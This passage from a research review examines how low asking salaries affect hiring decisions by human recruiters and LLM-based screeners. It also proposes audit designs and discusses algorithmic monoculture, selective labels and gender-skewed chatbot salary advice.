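Roussille argues that companies take the asking salary as a signal of quality they can't see on the résumé. A higher figure makes a candidate more expensive but also makes them seem more able, and they get more bids as long as the second effect is larger. In support, Roussille finds that candidates who asked for more than their résumé would predict tended to hear from more productive companies.

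To show how the signal could work, Roussille adapts Wolinsky's model of informed buyers. Candidates who ask for more than they are worth risk being found out at interview and losing the job to someone else. If that risk is large enough, they do better to ask for a salary that matches their ability. Companies gain different amounts from an able employee because some have more complex work to do, and each candidate hears from the companies that suit their level of ability. In this model, the number of bids at a given asking salary depends entirely on how many companies of each kind use Hired, so a candidate with a low asking salary may get few bids because few companies there want an engineer at that level.

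Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. An impressive project on someone's résumé may lead them to ask for a higher salary and also lead companies to contact them. Candidates who asked for more would then get more bids, even if the higher request didn't cause the bids. Roussille controls for a detailed set of résumé characteristics, but acknowledges that companies may interpret them in ways the analysis can't capture.

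The relationship between asking salary and bids is weak in any case. Among candidates with similar résumés, asking for $10,000 more was associated with about 0.09 more bids, compared with an average of 4.5 bids for candidates who received any. So even if companies did hold low asking salaries against people, this barely reduced their interest in a typical candidate.

### Why women's lower asking salaries were misleading

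Women on Hired asked for 6.6% less than men. Part of this gap reflects differences in experience and occupation, but women still asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés, or about $3,830 a year. An employer who treated every low asking salary as a sign of low ability would think slightly less of women than of equally qualified men.

A change to the website shows why this would have been a mistake. Until mid-2018, candidates typed their asking salary into an empty box. Hired then began pre-filling it with the median bid from the past year for candidates with the same job title, location and experience. Candidates could still enter a different figure. Roussille used data on more than 40,000 candidates to study the effect on software engineers in San Francisco, all of whom got the pre-filled box.

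Women began asking for 3.2% more, while men asked for about the same as before. The gap in asking salaries between men and women with similar résumés disappeared, as did the 2.5% gap in companies' bids. Hired had not told companies about the change, so the companies were responding to the new asking salaries, not to new information about women's abilities.

Judging by their résumés, the women who joined after the change were no more able than those who joined before it. Putting a suggested number in the text box still closed the gap, so the gap did not measure ability. Roussille thinks the most likely explanation is that women had underestimated what people with their résumés could earn. They did not just leave the suggested number in place, so they seem to have used it as information about the market. In the model of where asking rates come from, ignorance of the market rate is one of the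 "other causes" that make a low rate less informative.

Companies' decisions after interviews also suggest that women's lower asking salaries did not reflect hidden weaknesses. Interviewers should have discovered some of those weaknesses if they existed, but women who were interviewed were just as likely to get an offer as men with similar résumés. The gap in asking salaries was too small to detect among candidates with up to six years' experience and reached 5.4% among those with 15 to 20 years. An employer who read low asking salaries as a sign of low ability would therefore have most underestimated the most experienced women.

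Asking salaries may still contain information about ability. As with freelancers from cheap and expensive cities, an employer can compare candidates in similar circumstances, or show all candidates the market rate before they name a figure.

Employers did not seem to become less interested in women who asked for more. Compared with men, women received 0.19 more bids after the change, on an average of 4.8. They waited no longer for a first bid and were no less likely to get a final offer. The relationship between asking salaries and bids before the change implied an increase of about 0.18, so the result closely fits Roussille's account. But the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to +0.55, so the result also fits the view that companies drew no conclusion about ability and hardly noticed a 3% difference in asking salary. Companies might have reacted differently to a larger increase,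 or in a market where engineers were easier to find.

### What recruiters conclude from a counteroffer

Roussille had to infer companies' beliefs from their bids, but Chotiputsilp, Kim and Van Effenterre (2026) asked recruiters directly in *Negotiation, Employer Demand, and Gender Disparities*. In 2024, they hired 493 recruiters and other human-resources professionals in the United States and Canada to advise a software company on pay. Each received the résumés of 16 candidates. The company had informally offered every candidate $130,000, and each candidate had replied with a counteroffer. The company could pay up to $155,000, or more for exceptional people.

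The researchers randomly assigned each candidate a man's or a woman's name and a counteroffer either within the company's range or above it. Counteroffers above the range were about $28,000 higher on average. The recruiters estimated what else the candidate could earn, rated the candidate's skills and recommended what to do.

| Recruiters' view of the candidate | Counteroffer within the range | Counteroffer above the range |
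|---|---|---|
| Best outside offer | $139,606 | $152,907 |
| High technical skills | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| High teamwork skills | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| High initiative | 81.4% | 84.4% |
| Likely to accept the company's offer | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Suitable for a senior position | 57.2% | 66.1% |
| Recommended salary | $138,184 | $152,775 |
| Reject the application | 7.7% | 12.1% |

Recruiters who saw a higher counteroffer raised their estimate of the candidate's best outside offer by about $13,200, or 47 cents for each extra dollar requested. They hardly changed their opinion of the candidate's technical skills, and the small difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Only the initiative rating rose by clearly more than chance would produce (p = 0.004), which makes sense because asking for more money takes initiative.

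Candidates who asked for less therefore looked almost as skilled and much easier to hire. Recruiters rejected fewer of them, whereas a low-rate penalty would have led to more rejections. But recruiters also recommended fewer of them for senior positions. Recruiters may have taken the modest counteroffer as a sign that the candidate was less suited to senior work, or they may have suggested senior titles for expensive candidates to justify the salary.

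The estimated effects differed between men and women. Among men, a counteroffer above the range raised the share with a high technical rating by 3.4 percentage points and the share with high initiative by 4.5 points. Among women, the increases were 0.4 and 1.6 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The difference between the sexes was statistically clear only for teamwork ratings, so the results only tentatively suggest that recruiters were a little more inclined to read a man's request as evidence about his skills.

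A man who asked for little may therefore lose some standing that a woman would not. Chotiputsilp and colleagues note a penalty for men who made low counteroffers. Recruiters rejected 8.7% of men whose counteroffers were within the range, compared with 6.6% of women. But rejection rates were higher for counteroffers above the range, by 3.3 percentage points for men and 5.9 for women, so men did not improve their chances of a job by asking for that much more.

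The experiment used counteroffers rather than first asking rates. A "low" counteroffer was usually close to the $130,000 the company had already offered, so it was not suspiciously low. The recruiters also knew that every candidate had passed the company's technical tests, so they had less to learn about ability from a salary figure. They might have drawn stronger conclusions about an untested applicant who opened by asking for $95,000. They also earned a flat fee, so a bad recommendation did not reduce their pay.

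### Inferring ability and inferring bargaining position

A low figure may lead an employer to think that the worker is less able, which makes the worker less attractive. It may also suggest that the worker has poor outside options and would accept less, which makes the worker more attractive. The chance of being hired reflects the combined effect of both beliefs, so it can't show the effect of either one separately.

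Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2021), in *Salary History and Employer Demand*, measured the two beliefs separately. They hired 256 recruiters to review 2,048 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters did not know that the applicants were fictitious. The researchers chose at random whether each applicant disclosed a current salary, and they also varied the amount. Recruiters recommended whom to call back and what to offer, and then gave two more salaries for each applicant. The first was the highest the company should accept, which shows how much the recruiter thought the applicant was worth. The second was the salary the applicant would have an even chance of accepting, which shows what the recruiter thought of the applicant's other options. Part of the recruiters' pay was a bonus that depended on their recommendations.

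Compared with an otherwise identical applicant, someone whose disclosed salary was $10,000 lower changed recruiters' estimates as follows.

| Recruiters' estimate | Change |
|---|---|
| What the applicant is worth to the company | −$6,500 |
| The applicant's typical competing offer | −$7,700 |
| The salary the company should offer | −$6,800 |

The recruiters treated low pay as a sign of substantially lower ability, but they thought it was a stronger sign of what the applicant could get elsewhere. If the company has to match the competing offer, it loses $6,500 in value on a lower-paid applicant but saves $7,700, leaving it $1,200 ahead. It gives up about 84 cents of value for each dollar saved, which is below the dollar-for-dollar threshold. Consistent with this, recruiters called back lower-paid applicants more often.

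Agan and colleagues describe this as price signalling competition as well as quality. The competition signal matters more in hiring than in consumer goods, because an employer deciding what to offer has good reason to care who else wants the same engineer, while a shopper seldom needs to know who else wants the same bottle of wine.

Recruiters also partly corrected for the gender pay gap, a cause of higher pay that had little to do with ability. The researchers gave men higher salaries on average, to mimic the real gap. An extra dollar that a man earned because of that gap raised recruiters' estimate of his worth by 42 cents, compared with 64 to 70 cents for an extra dollar that came from working at a high-paying firm or from earning more than colleagues. Recruiters thought less of applicants who didn't disclose their salary, but they were more forgiving when the applicant was a woman. Surveys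 show that women are less comfortable disclosing their pay, so their silence is a weaker sign of a low salary.

Current pay should be better evidence of ability than an asking rate, because an employer who knows the worker's output has usually had a say in it, whereas the worker chooses an asking rate alone. A low asking rate may be better evidence of how badly the worker wants this job. The 84 cents should not be applied directly to the €300 developer, but if recruiters did not think low current pay was a bad enough sign to outweigh the saving, they have less reason to think so of a low asking rate.

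The experiments and the data from Hired seem to disagree. Recruiters preferred applicants with lower current pay and rejected candidates less often when their counteroffers were lower, while companies on Hired sent slightly fewer bids to people who asked for less. The experiments are better evidence of the figure's own effect, because the researchers assigned it at random. On Hired, people who asked for more may also have been more attractive in other ways. But the companies on Hired were making real hires, while the recruiters were giving advice about employees they would never work with. A company that will depend on an engineer for years may worry more about ability, and less about saving a few thousand dollars, than a recruiter who is only giving advice.

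A low figure affected workers' pay much more clearly than their chance of being hired. Using the change to the text box, Roussille estimated that asking for 10% more led to bids about 9% higher. Recruiters in both experiments also recommended lower salaries for people who had named or disclosed a lower figure.

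## Testing an automated screener for a penalty on low rates

In the experiments with human clients and recruiters, asking for less tended to improve a worker's chances slightly. A language model that scores applicants may not behave the same way, but it is much easier to test because an auditor can give it thousands of profiles that differ only in the asking rate, at little cost and without taking up clients' time. Hoffmann and colleagues ran such a test at Malt, the freelance marketplace behind the opening case, and found that developers who asked for less than the posted budget got lower scores.

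### The experiment at Malt

The researchers generated 10,800 profiles of full-stack developers, who work on both the pages users see and the systems behind them. The profiles varied in skills, years of experience, platform reputation, degree, working arrangements, past employers and first name, and each had a daily rate of €300, €350, €400, €450 or €500. Because each rate appeared with every combination of the other characteristics, the €300 profiles as a group differed from the €400 profiles only in the rate. The researchers also generated 16 project briefs that varied in company size, the recruiter's first name and working arrangements. Every brief had the same terms as the opening case, with a budget of €400 a day.

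Matching each profile with each brief gave 172,800 pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that Malt already used, scored the probability of hiring for each pair three times, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 2.5 meant a 25% chance. The three scores were identical for more than 97% of pairs. The average score was 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

The researchers measured each characteristic's effect against a strong reference candidate, a man with a European name, a master's degree, the right skills and experience, an excellent reputation and a rate of €400. This candidate scored about 8.4.

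| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No completed projects on the platform | −1.19 |
| Knows a very different programming tool | −0.69 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | −0.50 |
| Asks for €300 | about −0.48 |
| Knows a closely related programming tool | −0.3 |
| Has a bachelor's degree | −0.06 |

Hoffmann and colleagues report deductions of between 0.3 and 0.6 points for the four rates other than €400, the largest being 0.52. The figure for €300 is calculated from one of their group results, which gives a change of 0.033 points as 6.89% of the penalty.

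A deduction of 0.48 points lowers the predicted chance of being hired by about five percentage points. That is small compared with the penalty for inexperience, but it can change which developer a client sees first. A developer with exactly the right skills who asks for €300 would score about 7.9, while one who knows only a related tool and asks for €400 would score about 8.1. A client who followed the scores would hire the second developer and pay €12,500 more over the contract for a slightly worse match.

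Women lost more points than men for asking below the budget, and fewer for asking above it. Where women also tend to ask for less, as they did on Hired, they would be penalised for low rates more often and lose more each time. For men with Arabic-sounding names, the penalty for asking €300 was 0.033 points smaller, at about 0.45 points instead of 0.48. The difference is a third of a percentage point in the predicted chance of being hired, which would matter only between candidates who were almost tied. The model was also more sensitive to the rate when the brief came from a large company, although large companies can usually be more flexible.

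The researchers repeated the experiment with writers of web content designed to rank well in search engines. Scores again fell on both sides of the budget, but less steeply.

### What could have lowered the scores

Only the rate differed, so the penalty was for the low rate. It is less clear whether the model treated a low rate as a sign of low ability, although one of its explanations was that the rate "is below the offer, which may indicate limited experience".

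A screener could produce the same scores by deducting points for any mismatch between the profile and the brief. The prompt may have encouraged this by describing the model as an expert in matching freelancers with projects. No rate lowered a profile's score by more than 0.52 points, so asking for €100 too much can't have been penalised much more than asking for €100 too little. These are very different to a client, because the first raises the cost of the contract and the second lowers it. The similar deductions suggest that the model was responding at least partly to the distance from the €400 budget. The experiment can't confirm this, because every brief had the same budget and a €300 rate was always €100 below it.

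Also, the prompt was about how likely the developer was to be hired, not how good the work would be. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the answer may include the chance that the freelancer accepts the project. That could help explain the lower scores above €400, but not the lower score at €300, since a developer who asks for €300 should be especially likely to accept a €400 project. The model may also have been predicting how clients behave. If it had learned from its training text that clients avoid cheap freelancers, it could give the €300 developer a lower score without rating the developer as less able.

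The model's explanations don't resolve the question. Each profile stated the developer's years of experience, and the penalty for a low rate came on top of any penalty for inexperience. The required format also put the score before the justification. A language model writes its answer in order, so the justification could not have influenced the score and may be only a plausible reason produced afterwards.

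A better test would use the developer's reputation. If the model infers hidden ability from the rate, the penalty for a low rate should shrink when the profile contains good evidence of ability, because there is less left to infer. If the model instead compares the rate with the budget, the penalty should not depend on reputation. Hoffmann and colleagues varied both rate and reputation, so their data could show whether the penalty was smaller for developers with five top-rated projects than for developers with none. They report how the penalty varied with the freelancer's name and degree and with the type of brief, but not with reputation.

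Adding up a separate deduction for each characteristic explains 90% of the variation in the scores, and a more flexible method that allows for combinations explains 93%. The model therefore seems to have made much the same deductions whatever else was in the profile, which looks more like matching than inference. But the rate accounts for only roughly 2% of the variation, so the three-point gap between the methods could hide even a large difference in how the rate affected the scores of proven and unproven developers.

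The result also comes from one fairly old model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models with pairs of matching résumés and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between model generations. A low-rate penalty might disappear or grow in a newer model. Hoffmann and colleagues propose giving the same profiles to human recruiters, but they haven't reported doing so. Malt's web page of its researchers' papers, *Research That Powers the Future of Freelancing*, listed no follow-up in April 2026.

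### Simulated hiring with 43 models

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, tested many more models, but for a different purpose. They argue that economists can try out an experiment cheaply on language models, as rough stand-ins for people, before running it. One of their simulations is based on Horton's minimum wage experiment.

Horton and colleagues had 43 models choose between two applicants for a dishwashing job. One had a year's experience and asked for between $12 and $17 an hour. The other had no experience and always asked for $13. In half of the scenarios, a minimum wage raised any request below $15 to $15. In half, the prompt also stated that the typical wage was $12. Each model was given the 24 scenarios five times.

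The table compares their estimates of what the minimum wage did with what two simple rules would produce in the same scenarios.

| | Rise in hourly wage paid | Rise in experience of person hired |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: always hire the experienced applicant | $1.00 | none |
| Models, no typical wage stated | $1.31 | 0.08 years |
| Models, typical wage of $12 stated | $1.98 | 0.27 years |
| Rule: hire the cheaper applicant, and the experienced one if they cost the same | $2.17 | 0.33 years |

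The models' choices were closer to the rule that always favours experience when the prompt gave no typical wage, and much closer to the rule that favours the cheaper applicant when it gave one. Horton and colleagues suggest that a model not given a typical wage may infer one from the two applicants' wage requests, so changing a request also changes what the model treats as normal. They add that human managers might well do the same.

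The simulation provides little evidence about whether models penalize low rates. The experienced applicant's rate varies while everything else stays the same, so models that penalized low rates might hire this applicant less often at $12 than at $13. But the published estimates combine all six rates, so they don't show whether this happens. And when the prompt states a typical wage, no applicant asks for less than that wage. The experienced applicant is also always listed first, so a preference for the first applicant would look like a preference for experience.

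Studies of newer models and pay have mostly asked the model to name a salary rather than judge one. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) has models suggest a salary for each candidate, and *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) has them advise people on what salary to request. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, come closer to freelance hiring with a market in which AI agents running on five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 Nano, bid for one another's tasks and choose contractors by price, reputation and proposal. But the agents set their own bids, so a low bid may come with a weaker proposal or a worse record. No published study seems to have repeated the Malt test on newer models.

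### Low prices in shopping tests

Language models do not seem to avoid low prices in general. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested models on pairs of identical products at different prices. When one product cost 30% more, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Llama 3.3 never chose it. Nova Micro chose it half the time, as if the price made no difference. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a lower price made Llama 4 Maverick 93 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with about 9 points for human participants.

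A single line in the prompt can change how a model responds to price. The main models in *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) read the prices on almost every shelf but based their choices on the product when the prompt did not mention a budget. When the prompt described a shopper on a budget, they bought less of a product each time its price rose. Models also differ in how they respond to price. *PriceBench* (2026) had 23 models choose between the same hotel listings, and the rooms chosen by GPT-5.4 averaged $247 a night, compared with $393 for Phi-4 Mini.

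In these tests the models were given the quality, or the products were identical, so a low price was only a saving. An asking rate is different because the developer's ability is partly hidden. Gui and Toubia's *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) is more relevant because it examined how a model fills in facts the prompt leaves out. When the prompt gave a product a higher price, the model also filled in a higher price for a competing product and more time left before the first product expired. A longer shelf life is a kind of quality, so the model in effect linked a higher price to a better product.

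A model may also reject an offer because it seems too good. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) asked six models whether a user should accept money for waiting longer for an appointment, walking further, going hungry or enduring pain. Every model sometimes turned down money that came with no inconvenience, and models often called such offers "suspicious". A screener that reacts this way to a developer's low rate might lower the score without inferring anything in particular about ability.

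### An audit that changes only the rate

To separate these explanations, an auditor can take real job posts and applications, remove the names, and make several copies of each application that differ only in the asking rate. For a job with a market rate of €400, the copies might ask for €280, €320, €360, €400 and €440. Adding a few less round figures, such as €297 and €305, would be useful because some of the models that Cedro and colleagues tested behaved oddly when a payment was exactly €10, €100 or €1,000.

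Every prompt should state the market rate, so that the model does not infer it from the application. The prompt should also state that the client will pay the rate the freelancer asks for. Otherwise the model might assume that everyone gets the posted €400, in which case a low rate would save the client nothing.

The auditor then runs each copy with no posted budget, with a budget of €400 and with a budget of €300. The €300 budget is especially useful because a developer who asks for €300 is then on budget but still €100 below the market rate. If the screener penalizes distance from the budget, this developer should score better than one who asks for €400. If it treats a below-market rate as a sign of low ability, the penalty for asking €300 should remain.

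Each application also needs one version with verified ability and one without. The verified version might include a high score on a supervised test of the job's main task and a record of similar contracts. The other version should omit these without suggesting that the developer failed or refused a test. It should replace them with neutral text of about the same length, since Hoffmann and colleagues warn that more detailed descriptions may themselves affect scores.

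The auditor should ask for an overall hiring score and, in separate requests, about the quality of the work, the chance that the freelancer will accept and the value for money. If all the questions are in one prompt, the model may adjust its later answers to fit the first. Galdin and Silbert similarly scored written proposals with a prompt that tells the model to gather evidence for and against each criterion, then score it without considering the others.

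A model's stated rating of ability may not be what determines its hiring score. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity can check this more directly. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) locates the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a person's competence and uses it to study the model's hiring decisions. An auditor could measure whether lowering the asking rate weakens that pattern, and whether restoring the pattern raises the score again.

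Some of the variation in scores will have nothing to do with the rate, so an auditor should first run identical applications several times. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of commercial recruitment tools, examined whether the same CV always gets the same score for the same job.

The wording of the prompt can also change the result. Cedro and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet required about €11 to accept an hour's wait on a user's behalf, but less than €7 when the user asked in the first person. The same change raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's price from €0.20 to €1.19. If a low-rate penalty appears with one wording and disappears with another, the employer should report both results and test the wording it actually uses. The auditor should also vary the description of the employer. Varshney and Ganuthula (2025) did this with three models in *Signal or Noise?*,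 placing the job at a multinational, at a start-up or at no named company, and found significant differences in average scores in four of the eight conditions that involved only language models.

Scores can hide a model's preference if every candidate gets the same score. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate, while seven other models recommended every candidate with reservations. Asking the model to rank two or three candidates forces it to choose. The auditor should then change the order of the candidates, in case the model favours whoever comes first. Rankings can give different results from scores. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini rank three profiles at a time, skills became by far the most important factor, and names and degrees counted for more than they had in the scores.

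The audit needs enough applications to detect a modest effect. Suppose the difference in score between the €400 and €300 copies of an application has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. About 125 applications would then give an 80% chance of detecting an average penalty of 0.2 points. The auditor would need about 250 applications from verified developers and another 250 from unverified developers to detect a 0.2-point difference between the two groups' penalties, if each group used different applications.

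### Telling an ability inference from a matching habit

The figures in this table are invented. They show how two screeners might change their answers when the same developer asks for €300 instead of €400. The market rate is €400 in both cases, and all answers are on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Invented results: change when the rate falls from €400 to €300 | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring score, €400 budget, ability unverified | −0.5 | −0.5 |
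| Hiring score, no budget, ability unverified | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Hiring score, €300 budget, ability unverified | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hiring score, €400 budget, ability verified | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Quality of work, €400 budget, ability unverified | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Chance of accepting, €400 budget, ability unverified | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Value for money, €400 budget, ability unverified | +0.8 | −0.2 |

The first row resembles the Malt result, and the two screeners look identical there. The other rows show that screener A is matching the rate to the budget. Its penalty disappears when there is no budget, becomes a bonus when the budget is €300, and doesn't change with evidence of ability. Screener A also rates the €300 developer's work as highly as before, and as better value, but still gives a lower hiring score. A client who relied on that score would turn down savings for no reason.

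Screener B uses the low rate as evidence about ability. It applies the same penalty whatever the budget, predicts worse work from the low-rate candidate, and nearly drops the penalty once the profile contains good evidence of ability. This pattern fits an inference about hidden ability, although the inference may still be mistaken.

A third screener might lower its hiring score for a low rate at every budget without lowering its rating of the work. It may be predicting that clients will avoid a cheap developer, or reacting to an offer that seems too good. To help distinguish these explanations, a tester could ask it what share of clients would hire the developer and, separately, whether this client should.

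A real screener may penalise a low rate for more than one reason. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 points with a €400 budget and 0.2 points with none. The simplest explanation is that 0.3 points come from the mismatch with the budget and 0.2 from an inference about ability. With a €300 budget, the €300 rate would match and the higher rate would not, so the €300 rate should gain 0.3 points and lose 0.2, a net rise of 0.1. If the actual result is very different, the explanation is too simple. For example, the model may have treated the posting without a budget as a different kind of job.

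An employer who tells the screener to ignore the rate needs to repeat the audit afterwards. *Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026) tested this kind of instruction on models that valued a cheap necklace more highly when it appeared in a formal setting. The instruction reduced the effect by about a quarter in one model, but another model's estimates moved in the wrong direction.

### Comparing the scores with people and with later work

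An employer may also want to know whether its own recruiters would penalize the same applications. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest a way to get honest ratings from recruiters who know the profiles are invented. The researchers promise to use each recruiter's ratings to choose real freelancers to recommend to them, so careless ratings lead to worse recommendations. Another design comes from *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), in which 1,725 people with hiring experience compared two fictitious CVs and chose whom they would rather interview. Adding an asking rate to each CV would show how participants weigh it against skills and experience.

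Recruiters and the screener could agree and both be wrong. To check, the employer has to compare the later work of people with similar profiles who asked for different rates. It could record how much of each person's work needed correcting, whether they met deadlines and how much supervision they needed.

Suppose developers who asked for €300 a day produce work worth €30 a day less than similar developers who asked for €400. Screener B would be right to expect weaker work from them. But they also charge €100 a day less, so by the dollar-for-dollar rule the client still gains €70 a day by hiring one, and screener B should not give them a lower hiring score.

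The employer can't make this comparison fairly using only people who passed the screener. A screener that deducts points for a low rate lets through €300 developers only if they are unusually strong in other ways. Those developers may do excellent work even if a low rate predicts weaker work among applicants as a whole. To avoid this problem, the employer could choose a small random sample of qualified applicants before any scoring, interview all of them and hire without seeing the screener's scores. Using short, inexpensive contracts for the trial would reduce the cost of bad hires, but the results might not apply to a six-month project.

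## How automated screening can spread or weaken the inference

A recruiter who distrusts low rates affects only the applicants they see, but an automated screener that penalises low rates can affect applicants at every company that uses it. The screener's decisions also determine whose work each company later observes. AI is changing what else employers know about applicants, because chatbots have made written applications less informative while automated interviews can measure some skills directly. No published study seems to have examined asking rates under any of these changes in real hiring, so most of the evidence comes from related settings.

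### When many employers share one rule

Suppose a developer applies to ten companies and each rejects half of its applicants. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the developer is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If all ten apply the same rule to the same information, they reject the same people, so the chance rises to 50%. Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers an algorithmic monoculture.

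In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games, and for each job pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how the employer's current staff played from how other people did. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

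Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. Four independent decisions at the average rejection rate would produce about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied for ten positions, 4% (only about 20 people) got no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues also found that, for every number of applications they examined, rejection from every position was more common than independent decisions would produce at the actual positions' rejection rates. Few of these applicants were assessed by exactly the same model twice, but the models shared most of their games, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

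Correlated rejection has therefore been observed at a single vendor, but its cause is less certain. Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics records with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the fictitious applications were designed to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Good recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they could not tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

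Applying more widely lowers the chance of being rejected everywhere. When pymetrics scored 939 past applicants with 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. But people tend to apply for similar jobs. To bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, applicants would have needed 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

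Employers may reject the same people even if they buy different software. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a market in which each firm uses a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviews those near the top. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, around 20% of applicants still got no interview. That share was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one developer, and much higher when they all used the same model.

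*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which all firms share a complete ranking and no human reviews it. The firms would still have jobs to fill, so they would move down the list as the top candidates accepted other offers. If the ranking penalised low asking rates, a strong candidate would have fewer jobs to choose from, but a candidate near the cut-off could have none.

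The pymetrics models did not take asking rates as input, so nobody has observed a low-rate penalty spreading in this way. If screeners only matched rates to budgets, a developer who asks for €300 would lose points at a company offering €400 but not at one offering €300. If they treated the low rate as a sign of low ability, the developer would lose points at every company.

But an asking rate, unlike a game score, is easy to change. Developers who hear about the penalty can ask for €400. Those who still ask for €300 will increasingly be people who haven't heard about it or who badly need the work, so a low rate will be a weaker sign of low ability than before.

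### When nobody sees how rejected applicants would have worked

An employer learns how good a worker is only by hiring them, so a screener that rejects people who ask for low rates also prevents the employer from finding out whether those rejections were right. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. A "label" is the outcome that a model learns to predict, such as the quality of someone's work, and past decisions determine whose labels the employer can record. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes the problem in real recruitment records, which contain every applicant's characteristics but hiring outcomes only for those the firm interviewed.

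Suppose a company receives many applications from equally experienced developers, some asking for €300 a day and some for €400. Its screener badly underestimates the ability of those asking for €300.

| Per day | Developers asking €300 | Developers asking €400 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual value of the work | €430 | €460 |
| Actual gain to the company | €130 | €60 |
| Screener's estimate of the value | €330 | €460 |
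| Screener's estimate of the gain | €30 | €60 |

The screener correctly rates the cheaper developers as weaker, but it misestimates the gap. It recommends only those who ask for €400. The company hires 200 of them, and their work is worth €460 a day on average, as predicted. If the company retrains the screener on these 200 records, the estimate for the €400 group becomes more precise and the estimate for the €300 group stays at €330. Another 2,000 hires from the €400 group would not change the €330 estimate. The error lasts because the company hires nobody from the €300 group, just as a client's distrust of low bids lasts when the client never hires a low bidder.

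Suppose the company gives ten short contracts to qualified developers chosen at random from those asking for €300. If the value of individual developers' work has a standard deviation of €80 a day, the average for ten of them has a standard error of about €25. Their work only has to be worth €360 a day to bring the same €60 gain as the more expensive developers. An average of about €430 would be almost three standard errors above that, which would be good evidence that the screener is wrong.

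The screener estimates that each cheaper developer brings the company €30 a day less than one who asks for €400, so ten trials of ten days each would seem to cost €3,000. If the results correct a mistaken estimate, the company gains an extra €70 a day from each cheaper developer it hires afterwards, or €8,750 over a 125-day contract. If the estimate was right, the trials have cost the company about €3,000.

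Trial workers have to be chosen at random, or they may be unusually good. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows how an algorithm trained on the few people hired from a group held to a higher standard may overrate the rest of the group, reversing the original mistake. In the example, recruiters might accept a developer who asks for €300 only after a brilliant interview, and the developers they accept might produce work worth €500 a day. A new screener without access to the interview notes could then predict €500 for every developer who asks for €300, when the true average is €430.

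Statistical corrections can only partly make up for the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with cases where the original decision-maker knew things that the records omit. The data may then give only a range of possible values for an algorithm's performance.

Some people object to random acceptance because it decides something as important as a job by lot. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) derives an alternative for a simple case in which the decision-maker cannot tell candidates apart. The best policy there is to accept readily at first and become stricter only as evidence builds up. This requires no lottery, but only early candidates get the benefit of the doubt.

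Sharing a screener can make this problem worse or better. If ten employers have different views of low rates, some will probably hire low-rate developers and learn how they perform. If all ten follow one screener that rejects low rates, none of them will find out. But if each employer ran a trial and the vendor pooled the results, it would have 100 outcomes instead of ten, and the standard error would fall from €25 to €8. For asking rates, both possibilities are still theoretical. Incomplete hiring records are common, but no one seems to have documented a mistaken low-rate penalty that persisted because of them.

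### When some groups ask for less

A screener can apply the same deduction to everyone and still lower one group's scores more than another's. Suppose it takes off 0.5 points whenever someone asks for less than the budget, and 30% of women do so but only 20% of men. Women then lose an average of 0.15 points and men 0.10. An auditor who changes only the names on applications won't detect this, because a man and a woman who both ask for €300 get the same score. The auditor would have to compare scores at the rates that men and women actually ask for.

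Such gaps have appeared in real asking salaries, as on Hired.com. Chatbots could now widen them, because many people ask a chatbot how much pay to request. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested this with 86,000 queries from invented job candidates who differed only in gender. In the first 6,000, the candidates stated their gender and asked open-ended questions about negotiating. The suggested target was, on average, $2,408 higher for men than for women.

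The other 80,000 queries revealed gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) still recommended higher targets for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude, so a woman's asking salary could depend heavily on which chatbot she uses.

The models also ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and share options, relocation assistance and salary increases higher for men. A woman who followed this advice might ask for less money in exchange for working from home. Her low asking rate would then reflect the terms she wanted, which a screener using only the rate would not detect.

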